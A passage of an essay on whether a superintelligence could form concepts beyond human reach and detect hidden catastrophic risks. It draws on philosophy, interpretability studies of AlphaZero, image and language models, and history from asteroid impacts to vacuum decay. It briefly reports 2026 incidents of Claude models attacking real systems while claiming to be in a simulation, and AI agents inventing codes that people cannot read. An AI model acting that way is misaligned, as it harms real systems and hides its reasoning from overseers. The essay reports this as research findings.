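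So if a danger resembled a chess ending, people would not have to understand it to avoid it. But the program works only because its programmers could describe every position and define what counts as losing, leaving the computer to do the calculation. With Theory Z, people could not write down the positions, so they would have to hope that the danger showed up in a model built from concepts they already had.

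### How far tools can take us

Boudry and colleagues think people can understand a great deal by starting with the concepts they have and making new ones. They criticize pessimists for judging humanity by what a single unaided brain can do. Just as instruments extend our senses, other tools extend our thinking. Mathematicians can use computers to work with climate models that nobody could hold in their head. The physicists who found the Higgs boson collectively understand every detail of how they did it, although no individual does.

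These aids also combine. Writing makes longer mathematics possible, mathematics makes better instruments possible, and people can build one metaphor on another. For example, Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system, but people had first needed Isaac Newton's imaginary cannonball to understand why planets orbit. Boudry and colleagues know of no limit to these combinations. If there is one, they expect each advance to take more effort than the last, rather than progress stopping abruptly.

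They support this with a story about alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors observe that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and they report that humans will never understand curved space-time. Humans have since come to understand it, although their brains have hardly changed.

The examples in this persuasive story could only have been things that humans later learned. If the visitors had also listed something that we will never understand, Boudry and colleagues could not have told us what it was. We can learn little from past successes in science, such as the discovery of hidden dangers, about questions that nobody can ask.

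Boudry and colleagues also argue that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who says that humans will never understand something. That person must show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools that nobody has invented. McGinn can hardly do this for consciousness, and Torres cannot do it for any danger. But ignorance about future tools does not favour either side, because we also don't know that those tools will be enough.

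The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other mind can. He reasons partly from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer with enough memory and time can run any program that any other computer can. Deutsch thinks a more powerful mind could differ from a human one only in memory and speed, and that people can add to both with machines. In his view, claiming that other minds could understand an explanation that people never could is little better than appealing to the supernatural. Boudry and colleagues suggest more cautiously that animal minds may be like adding machines, which can do only a few fixed things, while human minds with their tools may be more like universal computers.

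But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. Similarly, a clerk could in principle carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning with pencil and paper, and write down its conclusion, without acquiring concept A. Deutsch believes that people can create explanations as well as follow instructions, but the universality of computers does not establish that they can.

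The clerk would also need far more time than one lifetime. A fast computer chip can perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations in a second. A clerk who performed one operation every second for 2,000 hours a year would complete 3.6 × 10⁸ operations in a fifty-year career, so she would need nearly three million careers to reproduce one second of the chip's work. She could use a chip of her own, but then the machine would be doing the reasoning and she would be reading the result.

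*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds that missing concepts are only one limit on what a mind can believe. A mind may also be limited in the form of its thoughts, the hypotheses it can arrive at, and what its physical machinery can handle. Humans might therefore have every concept needed to understand a danger and still miss it, because the theory that would reveal it is too long for anyone to think through or too unlike existing theories for anyone to come up with.

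### Whether concepts could be untranslatable

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of concepts completely unlike ours makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he tied having concepts to having a language, and argued that we would have no reason to call a creature's noises a language if we could interpret none of them. We can make sense of a partial failure of translation, but only against a background of things we do understand. Even then, it's hard to say whether the other speaker has different concepts or only different opinions.

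Thomas Nagel attributed to Davidson, among others, a view that he thought makes reality depend too much on us. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates this view as the conceivability thesis, which holds that if something exists, then somebody who counts as "one of us" could conceive that it exists. To count as one of us, a person must have mental abilities neither much better nor much worse than Nagel's own.

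In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argued against the view that it makes no sense to speak of things we could never conceive. He imagined people who never develop past the mental age of nine. They cannot conceive of much that exists, including much of what physics describes, so a philosopher among them who held this view would be wrong. Nagel thought that we could be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

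Nagel's example of people who remain mentally nine years old shows that we can't infer what exists from what a particular kind of mind can conceive. It's less clear how limited these people would be, since a society of them that could write, count and build instruments for thousands of years might understand more than any nine-year-old we know. The example also relies on our knowing some physics that they lack, which gives us an independent reason to believe that something is beyond their reach, and we have no such reason in our own case.

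Davidson's argument may not be much of a problem for Torres's argument, which requires only that a superintelligence have some concepts foreign to us. It could share most of our concepts and have three more, A, B and C. People could then understand nearly everything it told them, which would give them some reason to think the rest meant something too, especially if it led to successful predictions.

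### The versions that remain

The strictest version of closure holds that humans cannot give any true description of some aspect of the world, whatever tools they use and however long they have. Nobody has refuted this or given a convincing example of it. Theory Z depends on this version, so Torres can use it in the argument only as a possibility.

Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, defends a more modest version. He thinks human biology rules out some ways of representing the world but leaves no part of the world that we can't represent in some way. An alien scientist with very different mental abilities might have theories we could never understand about things we can describe in our own way. Quantum mechanics provides a small-scale example, since a state vector and a Wigner function represent the same facts very differently. Vlerick argues that those who believe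 in closure confuse our representations with the things they represent.

This modest version is plausible, and it may still matter for survival. A danger can be obvious in one representation and very hard to find in another. The rules of chess determine the result of every ending, but knowing them was not enough for experts to see that two bishops beat a knight. A mind with a better way of representing some part of physics might notice a disaster that human physicists could in principle derive from their own equations but never would.

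Time matters for the same reason. Vlerick and Boudry are right that a shortage of time is not closure in McGinn's sense, but people who die before they find a theory are no better off than people who could never have found it. Let *t*ᴅ be the time until a danger strikes, *t*ʜ the time in which humans and their present kinds of tools would discover it, and *t*ᴍ the time in which a superintelligence would. Strict closure means that *t*ʜ is infinite. But the machine's discovery can make a difference whenever

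*t*ᴍ < *t*ᴅ < *t*ʜ,

and this could be true if *t*ʜ were only a few decades. With Torres's Theory X, it is ten years.

This practical version of the argument does not depend on Fodor, McGinn or the chipmunk example. Nobody can tell a Theory X from a Theory Z in advance, but that no longer matters, because either would arrive too late. However, this version loses what made Torres's conclusion distinctive. If time is the only obstacle, more scientists, better instruments or a machine that thinks like a fast human might do as well as a mind that differs from ours in kind. A superintelligence with new concepts would have an advantage only where those concepts made a discovery much faster or were the only way to make it.

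Torres and the optimists may also disagree less than they seem to. Boudry and colleagues include every tool people might ever develop when they judge what humans can understand, and a superintelligence could be one of those tools. If so, a danger that only the machine can represent is not strictly beyond the reach of humanity with its tools, though it may be beyond every human brain. Torres could accept that description, because Torres wants people to build the machine to represent such dangers.

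## Whether machines form concepts that people lack

In Torres's collider example, Theory Z requires concepts that no human brain can generate. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting very many numerical weights) already outperform people at some tasks, and researchers can examine the numbers inside them. If machine learning tends to produce concepts that people lack, these networks may already show signs of it.

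A machine could have something that people lack in three senses. It may have detected a *missed pattern*, which people overlooked but can describe with concepts they already have. It may have a *missing concept*, a way of grouping things that people don't have yet but could learn. Or it may have an *unlearnable concept*, which people could never acquire with any teaching or tools. Only an unlearnable concept would be a difference in kind, as in Bostrom's quality superintelligence, and would give a machine Theory Z. But a machine that found a missed pattern in time could still save everyone.

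The best way to tell whether people missed a pattern or lacked a concept is to try teaching them what the machine has learned. If an expert can soon explain the finding in familiar terms, people had missed a pattern. If she has to work through many examples and ends up seeing the subject differently, they lacked a concept. A failed lesson is harder to interpret, because the concept may be unlearnable, the teaching may be poor, or the machine may have learned only noise.

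### Patterns in photographs

Researchers have known since 2013 that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier label a dog as a cat. Many treated this as a defect in the classifier. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that these changes alter patterns that usually do indicate what a picture shows, and that the network can use these patterns even though people can't see them.

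They defined this information precisely. Let *y* be +1 if a picture shows a cat and −1 if it doesn't, and let *f*(*x*) be some number calculated from the picture *x*. The feature *f* is useful for recognising cats if, on average over many pictures,

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0.

It is fragile if someone who can add a tiny change *δ* to each picture can reverse the connection:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] < 0,

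where the minimum is over all the changes small enough to count as tiny.

To show that networks learn features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to another class chosen at random. They then labelled the photograph with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Almost all the labels would look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

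Later work made the result less striking. Gabriel Goh showed the same year that some visible information had leaked into the altered pictures, although a version of the experiment in which leaked information would have pointed to the wrong class still gave about 44% accuracy. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the fragile features were largely useless to networks trained by several other methods, so the features may depend more on how the first networks learned than on what cats are like. People can also perceive the features to some extent. In 2023, researchers at Google showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked which looked more like a cat, and people picked the one altered to be more catlike more often than chance.

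These features are patterns that people miss. People can still calculate them and describe them as regularities in the fine detail of photographs, even if they can barely see them, just as they can measure radiation they cannot feel.

A clearer example comes from a network that Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google described in 2018. They trained it to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, using images from more than 280,000 patients. It also learned to tell men's eyes from women's. Given one photograph of each, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors could not do this and did not know that men's and women's retinas differed visibly.

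By 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues had found part of the answer. They trained their own network, studied images showing which parts of the retina affected its output, and listed fourteen possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine appeared in a fresh set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in another set. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more junctions and branches, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been no better than chance at telling the sexes apart and became much better.

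So the retinal result is also a missed pattern, because eye doctors already had the concepts "longer", "darker" and "branch". The network may also use differences that nobody has identified. But in 2018 a doctor could easily have supposed that the network had a concept people could not grasp, and would have had no evidence against this until somebody investigated.

### New ideas in chess

DeepMind's AI program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not have and teach them to grandmasters.

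The researchers searched for knowledge that the machine had and humans did not. By human knowledge they meant what people have already learned, which is much less than everything people could learn. Their study could therefore find concepts that people lacked, but successfully teaching those concepts would show that people could learn them.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, which we can call *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, *v*, so that the product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in the position. AlphaZero also searches ahead, and its search produces one line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. For every step *t* of these lines, they required

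*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻,

where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Among all the lists that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps irrelevant numbers out of the concept. Nobody had to tell the program in advance what to look for.

This gave them many candidates, most of them useless. They kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network and measured how well they could rebuild each concept from the patterns that each set produced. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the better match.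 This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on a few of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
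|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than they suggest.

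A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and accept that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped settle this, but the study had none. Researchers who test apes and crows also have difficulty ruling out simpler explanations for success.

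One puzzle illustrates the new ideas. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible exchange, and still come out ahead. Without Black's pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

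Strong players know every part of that plan, but the combination is new. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn strong assumptions about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero connects ideas and positions more flexibly. But they find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The concepts that grandmasters learned are the best available examples of missing concepts, although some may turn out to be missed patterns once somebody describes them well.

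The lack of improvement on five concepts does not show that they are unlearnable, because each grandmaster saw only about four examples of a concept before the final test. The chimpanzees that learned to sort objects by weight needed hundreds of trials. A better test would give people and an untrained network the same lessons for as long as either kept improving. If the network always learned a concept that many experts never did, that would be some evidence that the obstacle was in human minds.

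### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

An earlier study of the same program, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), provides evidence in the other direction. It reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. Its knowledge of openings grew rapidly around the time many of these concepts became predictable. This suggests that the nature of chess makes any good player likely to develop certain concepts.

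In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that something similar happens well beyond chess. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, AI models trained on different kinds of data for different purposes become more alike as they become more capable, because they are all approaching the same statistical picture of reality. If the hypothesis is right and human minds are approaching that picture too, a superintelligence might know far more than we do but have few concepts that are foreign to us.

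Two networks may use completely different numbers for the same picture, so researchers compare how each network arranges a whole collection. Huh and colleagues took pictures with captions and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item *i*, they found the *k* items nearest to it in each model, which we can call *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*), and counted how many appeared on both lists. The score for *n* items is

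*s* = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*.

Two models that arranged everything in the same way would score 1. With ten neighbours and about a thousand items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Even the best-matched models therefore shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. This is far more than chance, but most of the neighbours differed, and Huh and colleagues did not claim to know whether those differences were noise.

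In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence that different text models form similar representations. They translated one model's representations into another's without any matching pairs of examples, which should be possible only if the two have a similar overall structure. But the models were trained on human writing, so the similarity may come from their having much the same training data.

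A criticism from 2026 is that some measures of similarity tend to rise as models get larger, even if the models have little in common. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for the effects of scale and found much weaker evidence that whole representations converge, although models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It allows that two models could agree that a wolf resembles a dog and still organise the living world in very different ways.

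*Xeno-Interpretability* points out that two networks could independently arrive at the same distinction even if people had no description of it. If models represent reality more accurately as they become more capable, rather than simply becoming more like us, their concepts might first grow closer to ours and then diverge. A finding about vision hints at this. Drew Linsley and colleagues found in 2023 that as image classifiers became more accurate, they became worse at predicting the activity of cells in the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects.

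A machine's representation may also be hard to put into words and still correspond to something in many living brains. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a neural network that arranges molecules by smell. People have few words for smells, yet the network's arrangement predicts the responses of distantly related animals.

The evidence for convergence makes it less likely that machines that learn about the everyday world from human texts and photographs will form concepts very different in kind from people's. The evidence is much weaker for a machine that has sensors people lack or works on physics nobody understands, because Huh and colleagues assume that the models learn from data carrying much the same information.

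### What a language model cannot put into words

A language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined which of a model's internal representations it is ready to put into words.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with the model's internal state at one point in a text and at one layer, or stage, of its calculation. They measured how much a small change in that state would alter the model's final state there and at every later point. They then averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

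*J* = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*)],

where *t* is the point of the change and *t*′ is the same point or a later one. Multiplying an internal state by *J* and converting the result into tokens gives a list of words that such a state tends to make the model say, whether or not it says them this time. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to mention something from the way the model happens to use it in one text.

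When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count. The lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In another test, the model received the raw sequence of a protein, and the lens picked up the protein's biological function. Most people could not work out the function from the sequence, but biologists have the concept of it, so this is at most a pattern that people miss.

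Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of states they can build from a few of these word-related directions. Most of the model's representations lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They compare the J-space to the small part of brain activity that people can report and reason with. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the human brain inspired the comparison, commented on the work before its publication. Anthropic revised it partly in response to their questions.

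The paper therefore gives good evidence that a model contains a lot that it cannot readily report. People may still be able to describe it. Language models keep track of the number of characters in a line of text, for example, and people have a concept of that even if a model does not report it. Similarly, people cannot normally describe how their brains keep them balanced, but physiologists can study the process and explain much of it.

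The method would also be a poor way to find a concept that people lack. It describes every state with tokens from the model's vocabulary, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit into one token. If a model had a concept that no human language has a word for, the lens might miss it or produce a misleading list of related words.

The experiment that suppressed the J-space does bear on Theory Z. If complex reasoning in these models depends on concepts they can put into words, a foreign concept outside the J-space might influence their automatic responses, but the models might be unable to use it to work out that an experiment would destroy the Earth. This might not apply to a superintelligence, particularly one that had not learned from human language. The lens identifies the J-space only approximately, so suppressing it could also have removed something wordless that reasoning depends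 on.

### The search for foreign concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability* is about a possibility that the other studies leave open, which is that a model makes and uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It calls such a distinction a xeno-representation. One imagined example is a single internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that leads the listener to expect a different ending, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. People might call all of these "violated expectations", but the model's grouping could be more exact.

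The paper's formal argument is a version of the proof that some sets of numbers have no description in English. A model whose internal states vary continuously would have more possible distinctions between those states than there are finite descriptions. Real computers have finitely many states, so in their case some descriptions would instead be impossibly long. The paper also accepts that most of these distinctions have no meaning for the model. The proof therefore allows for xeno-representations but gives no evidence that a model has formed one.

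Its best empirical point is that most methods for studying a network begin with something people can name, such as sentiment or deception, and look for it inside the network. Finding many human concepts this way gives little evidence of how much else the network contains. This weakens the evidence from AlphaZero's human chess concepts, since researchers found those concepts by looking for them.

The paper also cites experiments in which AI agents that trained together to solve a task developed their own ways of communicating. Some of these codes worked almost perfectly but were very hard for people to interpret. This is evidence of opaque communication, but not necessarily of concepts that people lack, because the codes may express ordinary distinctions in an unfamiliar way.

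No experiment in the paper identifies a xeno-representation. The examples in its long catalogue, which have invented names such as "echoid" and "crystalloid", are hypothetical. The paper also discusses incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while stating that they were in a simulation. There was weak evidence that some of the models' statements did not match their internal states. The paper does not count this as a xeno-representation either.

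The proposed test is more useful than the catalogue. Researchers would first look for an internal structure that appears reliably in many contexts. They would then strengthen or suppress it, and use new data to check whether this changes the model's behaviour more than a random change of the same size. Finally, they would see whether attempts to describe the structure kept failing or giving different answers.

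A structure could pass this test without being a new concept. Networks often store several unrelated features in overlapping directions, so one direction might respond to both musical endings and mathematical proofs because it mixes two ordinary concepts. People would struggle to describe the mixture, and changing it would have reliable effects.

People might be able to learn even a structure that formed a single concept. In 2018, whatever the retinal network used to tell men from women could well have passed the test, since it worked reliably and no eye doctor could explain it. Five years later, ophthalmologists were learning part of it. At most, passing would show that people did not yet have a good description of the structure, which could be because they lacked a concept or because they had only missed a pattern. The paper avoids calling such structures permanently unknowable and expresses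 hope that people will come to understand some of them.

### Strange intelligence

None of these results is a confirmed case of an unlearnable concept, and the best examples of concepts that people lack come from chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to doubt that a machine with new ideas in chess will go on to have new ideas about everything else. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they argue that any single score for it would depend on an arbitrary choice of which goals and environments to count.

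Familiar intelligence, in their terms, has roughly the strengths and weaknesses we expect from people, who find language easy and abstract logic hard. Strange intelligence has a different pattern. For example, the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move.

What each system learned from helps explain this pattern. AlphaZero could develop unusual ideas about sacrificing a queen because it played enormous numbers of games in which such ideas could win, but those games contained no information about retinas. Image classifiers can likewise use faint patterns that predict a label, because ordinary training doesn't favor patterns that people can see. Their use of these faint patterns helps explain both why they are accurate and why tiny changes fool them so easily.

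Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people should not infer too much from single results. A system that makes an obvious mistake may still have outstanding abilities elsewhere, and one that excels at one kind of task may not have broad abilities.

A machine can also miss dangers that people find obvious. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Their program was a poor player by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. Human players could easily see the danger, but KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help during play.

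## What it takes to discover a danger on a cosmic scale

People have often discovered dangers that nobody a century earlier could have identified. Earlier generations sometimes lacked a theory, sometimes an instrument or a single measurement, and at least once they held a false belief that made the danger seem impossible. These discoveries give some idea of what a new kind of mind could contribute and what it would need besides concepts.

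### Extinction as an idea

According to the historian Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, people began to grasp that humanity might disappear forever only in the last couple of centuries. They had long told stories about the end of the world. But, as Moynihan explains on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, they assumed that if humans died out, the same species or something just as valuable would eventually appear again, because they believed the universe was as full of moral worth as it could be.

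People could already imagine everybody dying, but they couldn't take seriously the idea that the loss would be permanent, because a clear but false theory made them feel safe.

Moynihan (2019), in *The intellectual discovery of human extinction*, traces the change to earth science, the study of populations and the mathematics of risk, all of which emerged in the eighteenth century. Earth science supplied the most direct evidence. In 1796, the French naturalist Georges Cuvier argued from fossil bones that mammoths were a different species from living elephants and had gone extinct. Someone who believed in a full universe could still reply that mammoths would return one day. That reply became harder to defend about a century later, in the 1890s, when Louis Dollo proposed that organisms never go back to an earlier form, even in the conditions in which they once thrived. Maheshwari, in a review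 of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, describes how this principle made human extinction look irreversible.

In the interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan says that earlier generations were no less intelligent than we are, but had different background assumptions. If he is right, greater intelligence alone might not have helped them. A machine that learned mostly from human writing could also pick up our false assumptions.

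### Rocks and gamma rays

People had the concepts needed to understand an asteroid impact long before they had evidence that such impacts mattered. Newton's physics is enough to understand how a large rock could hit the Earth, and Edmond Halley suggested in 1694 that a comet had once done so. Astronomers found the first asteroid in 1801. But many geologists preferred slow, familiar causes to sudden catastrophes. In 1891, the American geologist Grove Karl Gilbert examined a crater in Arizona more than a kilometre wide, considered an impact, and decided that a steam explosion was more likely. Eugene Shoemaker later noticed that the crater resembled those from nuclear tests in Nevada, and around 1960 he and his colleagues found a form of quartz there that only enormous pressure can produce.

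The evidence that an impact could wipe out much of life on Earth came by accident. Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues were studying a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. They measured its iridium, a metal that falls to Earth in cosmic dust, to estimate how long the layer had taken to form. They found far more than dust could have deposited, and in 1980 they proposed that an asteroid had brought it. In 1991, geologists identified a crater of the right age and size beneath the coast of Mexico. So nearly 180 years passed between the discovery of the first asteroid and good evidence that one had caused a mass extinction, even though getting that evidence required no new concept.

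People could not detect gamma-ray bursts directly until they had instruments above the atmosphere, which blocks gamma rays. In 1967, American satellites watching for secret nuclear tests recorded a flash that didn't look like a bomb, and researchers at Los Alamos published the discovery in 1973. For more than twenty years, astronomers could not tell whether the bursts came from nearby or from distant galaxies. In 1997, thirty years after the first recorded flash, they measured the distance to a burst and found that it was billions of light years away, so it must have been extraordinarily powerful to be visible from Earth. If a burst happened within a few thousand light years and pointed at the Earth, it could destroy much of the ozone layer.

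### Two predictions about bombs

In 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. Physicists had developed the theory behind this question only a few years earlier, in the late 1930s, when they worked out how fusion powers the stars.

To answer it, they had to compare how fast burning air would produce energy with how fast hot air would lose it as radiation. If the losses were always greater, the reaction would die out. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would, and a 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion. By then the United States had exploded several bombs. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

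In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) contrasts this success with Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in the Pacific in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would be inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake in this prediction rather than the one about the atmosphere.

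The designers of Castle Bravo had a good theory and every concept they needed, but they lacked one fact about how an ingredient would behave, which they learned from the explosion. They could not have learned about a danger to the whole species in that way.

The work on the atmosphere was more cautious in one respect. The physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen would react more readily than they thought likely, so a moderate error would not have changed the answer. This method protects well against a wrong number, but much less well against an omission like the one Castle Bravo's designers made.

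### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things mostly use only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about bacteria built from the opposite forms. They feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise these mirror bacteria, which could then spread widely. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life and abandoned the work. The group thought nobody would be able to make such an organism for at least ten years.

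Louis Pasteur discovered the handedness of molecules in 1848, and immunologists had known for decades that immune defences depend on the shapes of molecules. A few people had raised the worry before, but working through it properly took specialists in synthetic biology, immunology and ecology, who do not normally work together. What Torres calls a weak superintelligence might have raised the alarm many years earlier by combining existing knowledge from these fields.

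This warning is also the only one here that came long before the danger could exist. Asteroids, by contrast, had been hitting the Earth for more than four billion years before scientists recognised the risk.

### What nature may be hiding

Nielsen (2023) believes that nature contains possibilities for destruction that remain hidden until somebody understands enough to see them. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Speaking as an expert in explosives, Leahy said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks this belief was reasonable, because the bomb was implausible to anyone who didn't know the new physics.

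Nielsen also discusses the "easy nukes" thought experiment from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb requires materials that are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

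In Bostrom's story, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The secret gets out or someone else makes the same discovery, and then anyone with a grudge can destroy a city. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky that this did not happen.

Szilard could not have known on his walk which of these worlds he lived in. He had the concept of a chain reaction, but he would have needed experiments to learn how hard it would be to start one. A superintelligence that had just thought of the same idea would need them too.

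Easy nukes contradict the physics of our universe, as far as anyone knows, so Nielsen adds his own example that does not. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain of which has a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But if somebody produced a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the sand would start to burn. Magnesium burns so hot that it would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the planet.

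The inhabitants would find this absurd until they knew a great deal of chemistry, and by then it would be easy to do. Nielsen asks whether people on Earth are ignorant of anything similar. His example makes the possibility easier to take seriously, but it doesn't show how likely it is. It also concerns a danger people might create once they understand something, whereas an asteroid can hit Earth without any human action. And the inhabitants could learn about fire, as we did, so the example illustrates a missing theory rather than a mind that could never form the concept.

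### Knowing the kind and seeing the instance

On 15 February 2013, astronomers watched an asteroid pass about 28,000 kilometres from the Earth. They had discovered it a year earlier and knew when it would arrive. The same day, a different asteroid, about 20 metres across, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Nobody had detected it beforehand because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

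Astronomers understood the kind of danger that both objects posed, but they had detected only one of them. More telescopes, especially in space, would have helped them detect the other. A superintelligence with no better telescopes would probably have missed it too.

Gamma-ray bursts are harder to predict because they travel at the speed of light, so no signal sent out at the same moment can arrive before the radiation does. But some bursts come from two neutron stars (the very dense remains of dead stars) that spiral towards each other and send out gravitational waves before they collide. In August 2017, detectors on Earth picked up about a hundred seconds of these waves, and a satellite recorded a short gamma-ray burst less than two seconds after they ended. Einstein had predicted gravitational waves a century before. An observer without his theory would have had no reason to build the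 detectors, and would have thought that such a burst came without warning.

This shows how a new concept can give us warning of a danger that previously came with none. It is the best historical support for the hope that a superintelligence would notice signs we overlook, but a new concept can help only if there is a sign to notice.

### Vacuum decay

Physicists describe empty space as the state in which all the fields of nature are at rest. A field may have more than one resting state, like a landscape with two valleys at different heights. Physicists call the state of a universe in the higher valley a false vacuum. The universe may stay there for a very long time, but under quantum mechanics it has a small chance of passing through the hill into the lower valley.

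Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, compared this to the boiling of a liquid above its normal boiling point. Small bubbles of vapour keep forming and collapsing, until one is large enough to grow. He credited Voloshin, Kobzarev and Okun with the first attempt at a quantitative theory. In the simplest case, the energy of a bubble of true vacuum with radius *R* is

*E* = 4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*,

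where *σ* is the energy of each unit of its surface and *ε* is the energy released in each unit of its volume. Energy cannot come from nowhere, so the bubble can appear only at the size that makes *E* zero, which is

*R*₀ = 3*σ*/*ε*.

The chance that a bubble appears in a given volume and time is proportional to e^(−*B*/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant. In units in which the speed of light is 1,

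*B* = 27π²*σ*⁴ / 2*ε*³.

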